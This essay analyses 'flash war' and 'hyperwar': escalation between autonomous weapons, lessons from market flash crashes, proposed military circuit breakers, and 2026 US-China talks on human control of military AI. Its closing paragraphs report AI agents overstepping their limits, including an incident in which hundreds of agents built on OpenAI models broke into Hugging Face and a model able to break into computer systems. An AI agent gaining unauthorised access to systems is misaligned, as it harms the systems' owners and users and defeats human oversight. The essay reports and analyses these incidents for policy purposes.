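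Nobody knows what the response ratio between two automated forces would be. It should be close to zero for some weapons, such as ship defences that fire only at incoming missiles, because they give the enemy's machines nothing new to respond to. Weapons also run out of ammunition, whereas a price can rise without limit. A clash between two patrols would therefore end quickly unless other units joined in, either because their software responded to the same events or because leaders ordered them to.

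There are also reasons to fear a higher ratio. A commander might set machines to answer strongly to deter attacks, and a machine that can't tell whether a shot is stray or the start of an offensive might always assume an offensive. In his talk, his 2016 report and the 2025 interview, Scharre does not estimate how often either would happen. His case that an exchange would grow rests mainly on the comparison with financial markets.

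### A flash war without autonomous weapons

Price and colleagues, three serving American officers, imagined a flash war in which nobody used fully autonomous weapons. Their article, published in November 2018 in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University, opens with this fictional war, set in May 2024. The American system, EARS, and the Chinese system, AMAS, both analyse intelligence and recommend actions, but neither can authorise an attack. China lets AMAS start non-lethal preparations by itself, in areas such as logistics and cyber operations. The United States has put EARS into service before completing its tests.

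| Local time | What happens in the story |
| --- | --- |
| 4:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat hits a Chinese vessel, which sinks with secret sensors and hypersonic weapons on board |
| 4:45 | A US carrier group enters the South China Sea |
| 4:47 | EARS reports Chinese cyber intrusions, satellite manoeuvres and logistics activity |
| 5:05 | AMAS reports heavier US military communications while American leaders discuss a response |
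| 5:15 | American leaders raise the threat level and order a show of force, following advice from EARS |
| 5:20 | Chinese leaders authorise a limited pre-emptive strike that AMAS has recommended |
| 5:20:07 | EARS reports missiles 73 seconds from the Philippines and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
| 6:24 | The fighting has stopped after a nuclear exchange that killed millions |

The two systems do react to each other. AMAS starts preparations, EARS reports them as signs of a possible attack, and AMAS then treats the American discussion of that report as a warning sign. But leaders must approve every attack. The Americans deliberate for about fifteen minutes before ordering the show of force, and the Chinese then have five minutes before they authorise their strike. Only the last decision, made with missiles 73 seconds away, leaves almost no time for judgment.

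This is not a flash war in Scharre's sense, because people approved the escalation at each stage and could have stopped it. The show of force is inadvertent escalation because American leaders mean it as a deterrent, but AMAS presents it to Chinese leaders as preparation for an attack. The Chinese strike is deliberate, though it rests on a false belief about American plans. Price and colleagues can call the whole episode a flash war because they take the term from UNIDIR and use it to mean a shorter time between decision and action. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania treats these as separate dangers, one in which AI systems escalate against each other and one in which commanders short of time defer to their machines.

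The story is weak evidence. Price and colleagues chose every event, and they had leaders accept three escalatory recommendations in a row, the last of them nuclear. If leaders had an even chance of accepting each one, the chance that they would accept all three would be one in eight. Price and colleagues expect leaders to accept, much as drivers follow the route on a map application because it is usually right. But a driver may have made hundreds of trips with the application, and no government could check a system like EARS against more than a few real crises.

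Scharre's main safeguard would not have prevented this war, since people are in the loop for every attack. Price and colleagues suggest other measures, including international limits on software that recommends strategic attacks and automatic delays between escalatory steps. They also think the two sides would probably have avoided the nuclear exchange if both systems had recommended contacting the other government. Leaders in the story have time to do this until the last minute or so, but they would not have time in the kind of flash war Scharre describes.

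## How the two ideas differ, and when speed causes escalation

Price and colleagues, like other writers, use "flash war" loosely, and "hyperwar" has become almost as vague. Allen, Husain and Scharre, however, use the two terms to make different kinds of claim, and different evidence would count against each.

| | Hyperwar | Flash war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of claim | A forecast of how armies will fight | A scenario in which automated forces fail |
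| Effect of speed | An advantage for the faster side | A hazard for both sides |
| Intent | A government chooses to fight this way | No government wants the escalation |
| Machines required | One side's are enough | Both sides' must react to each other |
| How the fighting ends | The slower side loses or gives up | People step in, weapons run out or the replies get weaker |
| What would count against it | Armies whose officers make the decisions beat equally well-equipped armies that leave them to machines | Automated forces meet very often and their clashes stay small |

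A single war could seriously weaken the case for hyperwar if both sides had good software and the side that left decisions to its officers won. Flash war is harder to refute, since Scharre claims only that one could happen. Even if automated patrols from two rival countries met a thousand times without any clash escalating, the risk of escalation at each meeting could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

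Both ideas are vague about how the fighting would end. Allen and Husain expect the slower side to lose, but a country that has lost its machines still has its people, and perhaps nuclear weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that, for political reasons, people will probably still have to suffer and die before wars end. A flash war might be over in minutes without a winner. The two governments would then have to decide how to respond to their losses, and they might keep fighting at an ordinary pace.

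### Hyperwar without flash war, and the reverse

If an army with automated command attacked one without it, this would be hyperwar but not a flash war, which needs two automated systems provoking each other. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer accept this limit, although they are among the strongest critics of autonomous weapons and belong to a group that campaigns for robot arms control. They write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that the escalation they fear would not occur against an opponent without such weapons. A war between two fully automated armies would also not be a flash war if both governments wanted a war on that scale.

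A flash war needs very little automation. Altmann and Sauer point out that some defensive systems can already fire automatically at the source of an incoming shot. If two such systems faced each other across a border, one stray shell could start an exchange, even if nothing else in either army were automated. The earlier point that ship defences give an enemy's machines nothing new to respond to holds only for systems that shoot at the missile and not at its launcher.

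In a passage of his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre takes up Allen and Husain's term and connects it with the loss of control he had previously described as flash war, though he doesn't use that phrase there. The website Big Think published the passage as *Hyperwar*.

Scharre starts with how many people or units one person can direct. Military squads mostly have between seven and fourteen members, about as many as a sports team has on the field, and each larger formation usually combines three to five smaller ones. He attributes these numbers to the limits of human cognition. Software could coordinate thousands of drones that move independently and adjust to each other. If such swarms won battles, other armies would have to copy them, and the old hierarchy of platoons, companies and battalions might get in the way. People would set the goals and perhaps intervene occasionally. He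 quotes Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college, who expects that people "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines".

Scharre concludes that leaders might still choose whether to start a war but lose the ability to control its escalation or end it when they wished. He considers this unlikely in the near or even medium term, and thinks swarming across a whole battlefield is probably decades away, if it comes at all.

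He doesn't give enough support for the step from losing control of a battle to losing control of a war. A government that can't follow each drone might still be able to order all of them to stop. Machines might even stop more promptly than scattered soldiers would, as long as the order reached them. In Leys's scenario of the submersibles, it failed to reach them. Leaders would therefore lose control over escalation if communications failed or if an exchange grew so fast that the order came too late, but hyperwar alone would not be enough.

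### A worked example

How fast an exchange grows depends on the response ratio, the length of each cycle and the time people need to step in. The numbers that follow are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose two automated forces exchange fire with a response ratio of *r*, and people can stop them after 120 seconds. If each reply takes *c* seconds, there is time for 120/*c* replies, and the last is *r*^(120/*c*) times as strong as the first act.

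| Length of a cycle | Replies in 120 seconds | Final strength if *r* = 1.1 | Final strength if *r* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 1.21 times the start | 0.81 times the start |
| 10 seconds | 12 | 3.1 times the start | 0.28 times the start |
| 1 second | 120 | About 93,000 times the start | About 3 millionths of the start |

Speed amplifies escalation only when the response ratio is above 1. With a ratio of 1.1, cutting the cycle from a minute to a second turns a slight increase into a catastrophe. The same cut makes an exchange with a ratio of 0.9 die out sooner, and even if nobody intervened, all the acts in that exchange would add up to only ten times the first one at any speed.

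Small differences in the ratio have large effects when cycles are short. With one-second cycles, a ratio of 1.02 gives a final strength of about 11 times the starting strength, while a ratio of 1.1 gives about 93,000 times. No army could measure an enemy's behaviour accurately enough to tell those two cases apart in advance. Intervening earlier limits escalation about as much as lowering the ratio does. If people could stop the exchange after 30 seconds, a ratio of 1.1 would multiply the strength by only about 17.

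The ratio also depends on how each side judges the other's acts, so a conflict can escalate inadvertently. Suppose both governments set their machines to answer every blow with one 10 per cent weaker, but their sensors overestimate incoming blows by 25 per cent. The true ratio is then 0.9 times 1.25, or 1.125, and the exchange grows although both sides meant it to shrink.

The least realistic assumption is that the ratio stays the same throughout. The ratio might fall as each side loses the means to reply, or jump if an attack destroyed something one government valued far more than the other had realised.

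### Flight times, magazines and computer networks

Real forces would run out of weapons long before an exchange became 93,000 times as strong. If each side in the example has 100 missiles and the exchange begins with a single missile, with the ratio still 1.1 and the cycle still one second, the side that replied first can no longer send a full reply after 31 seconds (allowing for fractions of a missile). No salvo up to that point has contained more than about 17 missiles. The limit on ammunition prevents the explosive growth, but the two sides still fire nearly 200 missiles, and the exchange ends a minute and a half before anyone could have stopped it.

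Flight time slows escalation more, at least if each side waits to be hit before it replies. Altmann and Sauer put the flight time of a ballistic missile at 10 to 30 minutes, and that of bombers and cruise missiles at up to several hours. In the example, no reply would then come within the 120 seconds. An army can avoid this delay by responding to the launch instead of the impact, but it then has to act before it knows what the missile will hit or, in some cases, whether there is a missile at all.

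Altmann and Sauer are most worried about swarms that two rivals have deployed close to each other during a crisis, because weapons then need only moments to arrive. They consider an agreement between the leading states to limit or rule out such encounters, but doubt that any state able to build the swarms would sign it, because signing would mean giving up too much military capability.

Cyber operations have fewer of these limits. Code can cross the world in a fraction of a second, and copying it costs almost nothing. In March 2016, Robert Work said the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, and he gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples (quoted in Altmann and Sauer).

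Even so, an attacker usually needs to find a way into a particular network beforehand, and the defender may close it once it has been used. Each side therefore has a limited supply of such openings, much like ammunition, and neither knows how many the other has. Many cyber attacks also do little physical damage. The greater danger may be that a fast exchange between computer networks disrupts a warning system or a military command link. The government that depends on it could mistake the disruption for preparation for a major attack and, after deliberating at the usual pace, respond with conventional weapons.

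### Whether speed makes the replies stronger

The example treats the response ratio as given. Scholars disagree about whether fast weapons would also raise it, and they mostly argue without formal models. In *Article Review 137*, Grauer (2020) summarises a September 2019 special issue of the Journal of Strategic Studies on new technologies. The issue includes a formal model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in which a build-up of cyber weapons on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. But that model covers how much the two sides invest, not how quickly they reply to each other.

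Caitlin Talmadge studied whether technology caused escalation during the Cold War, looking at nuclear weapons, precision targeting and the means of attacking an enemy's command systems. She concluded that these technologies by themselves rarely created a reason to escalate. More often, they could accelerate pressures that came from political and military decisions.

Her conclusion fits the arithmetic well because she treats technology as an amplifier. But it is less reassuring about autonomous weapons than it might seem, because people decided how to reply during the Cold War, whereas in a flash war programmers and commanders would have set the replies in advance, perhaps for very different circumstances.

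Altmann and Sauer think that speed can cause escalation as well as amplify it, because it leaves people no time to check whether an attack is real. If two swarms face each other at close range, each must react to signs of an attack within a split second or risk destruction. A swarm's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, or misread a sudden manoeuvre. A response ratio can't describe such a case, because there is no first act to compare the response with. Altmann and Sauer point to Cold War false alarms in which people had time to check and held back. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one of these alarms, and a training tape loaded into a warning system caused another.

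Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, gives the main reason to doubt that armies would field weapons like these. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he objects that in many of the alarming scenarios, armed forces act against their own interests. Commanders want their weapons to work and test them strictly, and leaders do not want to limit their own choices about escalation. He notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not use AI in key decisions about nuclear weapons.

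This objection is very strong for nuclear weapons, which are Horowitz's main subject. It is weaker for a drone or a missile battery, where a mistake does less harm and a delay may lose the battle. Altmann and Sauer agree that armies have a reason to keep people in the decision, since they risk hitting their own forces, but expect competition to erode that restraint, as Work feared.

Horowitz expects the danger to change with experience. People tend to trust a new technology too much and stop looking for errors. After some accidents they may trust it too little, even as it improves. Eventually, their expectations come to match what it can do. He calls these the automation bias, trust gap and calibrated periods, and he thinks AI is most likely to upset the nuclear balance in the first. Training could shorten that period. But he warns that too much distrust is also risky, because operators might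 ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

Leys is more pessimistic about learning from experience. He argues that uncertainty about how rival systems interact will not decline over time, because both sides keep replacing their software and lessons from the old systems may not apply to the new ones. He compares this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played against itself and developed strategies that experts found utterly foreign.

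Horowitz and Leys may both be right, because they describe different kinds of knowledge. An army uses its own software every day and can learn when to trust it, but it will rarely encounter an enemy's software in a real crisis. Flash war depends more on these encounters, so the calibration Horowitz hopes for would probably come later there than elsewhere in the military.

Faster detection can also reduce the danger. Horowitz points out that software which recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and software confirms the launch after one minute instead of three, leaders have nine minutes left instead of seven. In the worked example, this would correspond to people stepping in earlier. Faster detection does little good, however, if the army uses the time saved to launch its own weapons sooner, or if automation bias leads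 people to accept a false warning.

### The incentive to strike first

Leaders might also start a war deliberately because they expect it to be fast. This is how hyperwar could most easily cause a war that neither side had wanted. It differs from flash war because someone decides to attack.

Altmann and Sauer give three reasons why autonomous weapons would encourage surprise attacks. The weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, which lowers the political risk of an attack. They may also be cheap enough to throw away. Finally, a swarm that arrives from many directions at once is very hard to stop, which gives each side a reason to attack first. Altmann and Sauer don't think any of these reasons would be decisive alone. For instance, a government is not necessarily more likely to use a weapon because it is cheap.

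Horowitz took a more cautious view in "When Speed Kills", his article in the 2019 special issue. In a talk with the same title, summarized in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he distinguishes two features of autonomous weapons, the potential for faster operations and for less human control over battlefield choices. According to Grauer, he argued that speed could tempt a government to attack first, but that doubts could hold it back. The government might not trust its own machines, and it wouldn't know what rules the enemy's machines would follow when they retaliated.

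A simple calculation shows how these pressures work against each other. Suppose a government rates the loss from a war it starts at 50 and the loss from a war in which the enemy strikes first at 60, while peace brings no loss. On these figures alone, attacking makes sense only if the government puts the chance of an enemy attack above 50/60, or about 83 per cent. If faster weapons raise the loss from being hit first to 100, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. If the government then doubts its own machines and rates the loss from starting a war at 80, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, and real leaders have other reasons not to start wars.

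The enemy is making the same calculation, so when one side lowers its threshold for attacking, the other sees more danger. Unreliable weapons on both sides would reduce this danger by making both governments hesitate. Altmann and Sauer worry about this same unpredictability. It may deter a leader who is still deciding whether to attack, but it won't restrain two automated systems that governments have already switched on.

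*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports Horowitz's related point that fighting at machine speed may let a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner.

### Confidence in the second strike

A government with nuclear weapons might worry that a fast conventional defeat would leave it no time for a considered decision about using them. Horowitz says it could then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, or authorise lower commanders in advance to use the weapons. Either step would make a nuclear war by mistake more likely, even if automated systems had never caused escalation by reacting to each other.

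He also gives the counterargument that nuclear states already plan for losing a conventional war, and that a rapid defeat on the battlefield does not remove their ability to retaliate. This argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one could disable the other.

Horowitz therefore makes the risk depend mainly on second-strike capability. The more confident a government is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to accept unreliable software for the sake of speed. He suggests this may help explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles, including an underwater one called Poseidon, though its existence is disputed. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might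 be similarly tempted. Dictators have a further motive, since machines would make them less dependent on soldiers who might disobey or turn against them.

But a government's confidence in its second strike may depend on AI. Software that combined data from drones and other sensors might find the mobile missile launchers and submarines that are supposed to survive an attack. Horowitz thinks this would be hard, because an attacker would have to follow all the launchers at once, send their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved. At sea, small underwater drones lack power and communicate poorly, and covering even a known route would take a very large number of sensors.

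Altmann and Sauer might not dispute this. They say that swarms could threaten missiles, command systems and exposed parts such as antennas and air intakes, and that this possibility would make nuclear states more nervous even if the attacker had little confidence of success. The difficulties Horowitz describes would discourage a cautious attacker, but they reassure the defender only if it knows how poorly the attacker's system works, which armies rarely reveal to their enemies.

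Horowitz's article appeared in a set of papers in the Texas National Security Review. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the set, is more pessimistic than Horowitz's article and argues that new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, and that leaders may no longer behave as rationally as deterrence theories assume. Horowitz replies, in effect, that a secure deterrent still gives governments a reason to be careful. He admits it is too early for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, so his argument is a prediction about which governments will take the most risks.

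The prediction is plausible, but it covers only part of what Scharre fears. A flash war could begin between conventional patrols even if both governments had secure nuclear forces. Confidence in those forces might persuade the governments to stop after the first exchange, if they regained control in time, but it would not have prevented that exchange.

Horowitz proposes an agreement to share information about autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he credits with slightly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. The proposed agreement could help a government persuade its rival that a machine had fired by mistake, though he expects it to work best in peacetime. He also suggests that countries promise to keep a person in control of every nuclear launch. He acknowledges that the countries least sure they could strike back after a nuclear attack might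 refuse, because they fear an attack fast enough to kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation.

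## Evidence from financial markets, and the case for circuit breakers in war

Governments would have to adopt Horowitz's proposals before a crisis. Stock and futures exchanges also have a tool they can use during one. This is the circuit breaker, which automatically halts trading when prices move too fast. Scharre uses the flash crash of 2010 to argue that a clash between machines could escalate, and other writers want to adapt the circuit breaker for war. Both the argument and the proposal depend on what happened in the markets.

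### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and shares. Prices had been falling all day, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. The main share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, leaving them nearly 10 per cent below the previous day's close. They regained most of the sudden loss almost as quickly and closed about 3 per cent down.

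The sudden fall began in Chicago in the market for E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

| New York time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders, who have been buying, start to sell |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
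| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading in the contract for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling |

The fund company wanted to protect its shareholdings against further losses, so it set its program to sell fast enough to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. That is normally a cautious instruction, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But much of the trading that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any moment. They bought contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. The program measured only the volume of trading, so it sold faster. Pete Kyle says in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this probably increased the sale's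 temporary effect on the price.

This loop had a response ratio too. If each contract the program sold caused five contracts' worth of trading in the next minute, the program would then sell 9 per cent of that, or 0.45 of a contract, and total trading would level off at about 1.8 times its ordinary volume. For trading to grow indefinitely through this loop alone, each contract sold would have to cause more than 11 contracts' worth of trading. The figure of five is hypothetical, but it shows that feedback can make a sale much more disruptive even when trading eventually levels off.

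According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund company sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, out of about 80,000 sold by all investors who were reducing their holdings. Investors buying to keep bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders were left with the difference, which they did not want to hold.

The pause worked even though the fund company's program went on selling for more than five minutes afterwards. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. Five seconds was too short for anyone to find out what had gone wrong. Drum (2010), a writer at Mother Jones, found it rather frightening that a market could fall and recover at speeds no human could match.

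It also covered only the Chicago contract. Shares in individual companies kept falling, because many trading firms' systems had switched off automatically and some firms then decided to stay out of the market. With few buyers left, some orders were filled at placeholder bids of a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from their levels a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

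### What caused it

The regulators traced the crash to the fund company's sale in an already nervous market. The New York Times, as Drum quotes it, took their report to mean that nobody had manipulated prices. But in April 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating them. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016. He may have helped to scare buyers away, but by the authorities' own account he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

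Andrei Kirilenko, then an economist at the CFTC, worked with Kyle and two other colleagues on records that identified the account behind every trade. They found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. These firms bought in the first minutes, which slowed the fall, and then sold what they had bought, which made it worse. Kyle adds that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

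This is probably the most useful finding for understanding flash war. The programs worked on Thursday just as they had on Wednesday, when they were harmless, but they did damage because other traders' behaviour had changed. Two rival patrols could likewise meet peacefully for years and then clash in a crisis, even if neither side's software had changed.

But the crash is weaker evidence for escalation by machines alone. People decided to sell $4.1 billion of contracts on a bad day for the market, and the machines amplified the effect of that decision. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* overstates the regulators' findings when it reports that they identified high-frequency algorithms as the "primary drivers". It also states that the Dow Jones index fell more than 9 per cent in five minutes, although nearly half of that loss came earlier in the day.

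### Knight Capital and the halts of August 2015

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order, published in October 2013, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-handling servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, and that function was still on the eighth server. It kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. It produced more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

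Knight's failure differed from the flash crash because its program would have kept sending orders whatever the firms trading with it did, and switching off one company's computers was enough to stop it. The closest military case is a weapon that keeps firing at the wrong target. An army can guard against that by itself, by putting limits on its own system. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls of that kind.

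After the flash crash of May 2010, the exchanges added circuit breakers for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first version, which halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Regulators later replaced this with price bands that move with the market. The bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day.

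Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, trading in some of the shares had stopped or not yet begun, so traders couldn't tell what some baskets were worth and held back. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter while the index was down only about 5 per cent.

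The halts stopped individual prices from falling further, but they also deprived everyone else of information. A military pause that shut down sensors or data links could likewise deprive neighbouring units of information, and they would have to guess. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's proposal avoids this problem by keeping surveillance and reconnaissance running while attacks stop.

### How far armies resemble markets

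Neither traders nor armies know their rivals' programs. But trading programs meet millions of times a day, so their makers soon learn how rivals usually behave, whereas opposing military systems would rarely exchange fire before a war. Investigators of the flash crash could examine a complete record of trades, yet regulators took almost five months to publish their findings, and the argument about causes lasted for years. War is more dangerous in this respect, because after a clash at sea each government would have only its own data and might have hours to decide what had happened.

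On speed, war is mostly safer, because missiles take longer to arrive than trades or computer code.

Markets also spread shocks through shared infrastructure. Every trader sees the same prices, and a fall in the E-Mini in Chicago reached hundreds of shares in New York within minutes. Opposing armies have no common price, so a clash between two patrols does not automatically change what units elsewhere do. That becomes less true as each army connects its own forces. If every battery in a theatre received the same alert and raised its readiness at once, a local incident could spread in much the same way.

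A firm that stops buying in a falling market makes the fall worse for those still trading, as happened with shares on 6 May, but in war a battery that stops firing gives the other side less fire to respond to. If both sides' machines respond only to incoming fire, an exchange of fire should therefore be easier to stop than a crash, because either side can end it by ceasing fire.

Damage is much harder to reverse in war than in financial markets. Exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades of the 2010 flash crash, but military losses such as a sunk ship can't be undone. Low prices also attract buyers who think the shares are worth more, and their purchases push prices back up. War has no similar correction, and an army that has just lost half its launchers may look like an easier target. War also has no outside regulator with authority over both sides.

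Most traders want a crash to stop because they need a market that works the next day, and neither government in a flash war wants the escalation. But a trader can accept a halt without worrying much about who made the last trade, while a government that has just lost a ship may refuse to stop until it has fired back. Markets are good evidence that fast programs can amplify a shock in ways their makers did not expect, but much weaker evidence of how two governments would behave after the first minute.

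### What would trip a military circuit breaker

CNAS asked in *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020) whether feedback like that in the flash crashes could make military AI unstable, and noted that markets now have rules to contain it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of such rules. Arms treaties would require a circuit breaker in every autonomous weapon and decision-support system. If an "escalation metric" rose too quickly, all these systems would pause or scale back offensive action. The metric might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use.

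These measures are too slow for the danger. In the earlier example of two forces with 100 missiles each and a response ratio of 1.1, one side ran short after 31 seconds. No new combatants had joined, no new front had opened and nobody had used a new type of weapon, so the metric would not have changed. It would work for a war that grew over several days, but leaders would have time to notice that growth without the metric.

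A market has one price that everyone can see, and the nearest equivalent that an army can measure reliably within seconds is its own fire. Suppose one side in the example lets its machines fire only ten missiles before a person must approve more. If the other side's machines only answer fire, they send about eleven in return and then stop. The exchange ends after about 11 seconds and 21 missiles, even though only one side adopted the cap. The cap would have to exempt interceptors aimed at incoming missiles, since a ship that reached its limit during an attack could be lost.

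### Pausing alone, and pausing in front of an enemy

The cap works only if the firing is a mistake. If the enemy has begun a deliberate attack, its missiles keep coming, and a side that locks its offensive weapons for the two minutes people need to step in could lose many of them on the ground. An army would be reluctant to pause alone mainly because it doesn't know, when the breaker trips, whether the attack is deliberate.

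An opponent who knew the rule could also exploit it. They might use cheap decoys to draw enough fire to use up the cap just before a real attack, much as Sarao misled traders with orders he never meant to fill. They could also take territory slowly enough to stay below the threshold. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recognises this danger and suggests using metrics that detect subtler aggression and giving defenders a right to respond in proportion. It accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats in order to stop a skirmish from becoming a larger war. A government that expects to be the defender may not accept this, especially if a defeat means losing an island.

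Circuit breakers can cause the rush they are supposed to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced one for its share market that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, because investors hurried to sell before the second limit stopped trading. The authorities suspended the system that night. Commanders who expected a circuit breaker to lock their weapons in a few seconds would have a similar reason to fire before it did.

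A treaty that bound both sides would reduce these risks if each could check that the other complied. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for cooperation. That organisation's inspectors can count and examine physical stocks, whereas a circuit breaker is software that an army could remove within hours of an inspection. Armies also have good reasons to keep such software secret.

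The same article also argues that putting people in charge of the pause may not help, and could even worsen escalation by adding complexity and uncertainty. Its evidence is that investors deepened the crash of 2010 by selling their holdings. That is partly right, since firms that chose to withdraw made the crash worse, but investors also helped to end it by buying once prices had fallen far enough. The article's military example is a commander who has minutes to respond after an AI system reports that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land between Belarus and Kaliningrad. Such a commander might accept the machine's advice, and would then be useless as a safeguard but no worse than the machine alone.

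Knight Capital is a better example for the argument. While looking for the fault, the firm's staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began sending unwanted orders too. People who try to repair a system they don't understand can do more damage than the original fault. Stopping a system is much simpler than repairing it, and Knight would have lost less if it had disconnected all eight servers at once. This is a reason to give a supervisor one control that halts offensive fire, and to leave the diagnosis until afterwards.

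### Rules that both sides can see

Countries can check compliance with some rules without access to the other side's software, because the rules cover behaviour that anyone with a radar can observe. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the United States, China and 19 other countries adopted in 2014, advises captains not to point guns, missiles or fire-control radars at ships they meet. The code is voluntary and was written with crewed ships in mind, but programmers could build the same restraint into an uncrewed vessel.

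Another possibility is to keep rival automated patrols at least 36 kilometres apart. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would take 120 seconds to cover that distance, which would give people the time assumed in the earlier example, provided each side waited for the impact before replying. Such a rule would not stop a government that wanted war, but it would slow an unwanted clash, and each side could see at once if the other broke it.

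On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported a much broader understanding with China. He said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who had met in Shenzhen the day before, had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

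Even if both governments followed the rule strictly, it might not prevent a flash war. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. If approving the operation is enough, two governments could each send out an automated patrol with a person's approval, and the patrols could still end up shooting at each other. A patrol may not count as a major operation anyway. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking. Without them, it is hard for negotiators to specify which decisions a person must make.

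### The US-China incident channel

The two governments have made a little more progress on a crisis channel. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. They match closely, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

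The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of a channel between the two countries to a meeting in California in 2023. At talks in Switzerland the following year, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said they naturally saw any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. In November 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration took up the idea of a channel in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could break into computer systems, had alarmed both governments. Sullivan's remark suggests that China might also distrust an American plan to put circuit breakers in Chinese weapons.

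The channel's likely uses are mostly civilian. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says one likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

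A government can use a channel to warn others only about what it knows. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report that August, the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A government that learned this a week after the attack ended could not have warned anyone in time, and most crises would allow far less than a week.

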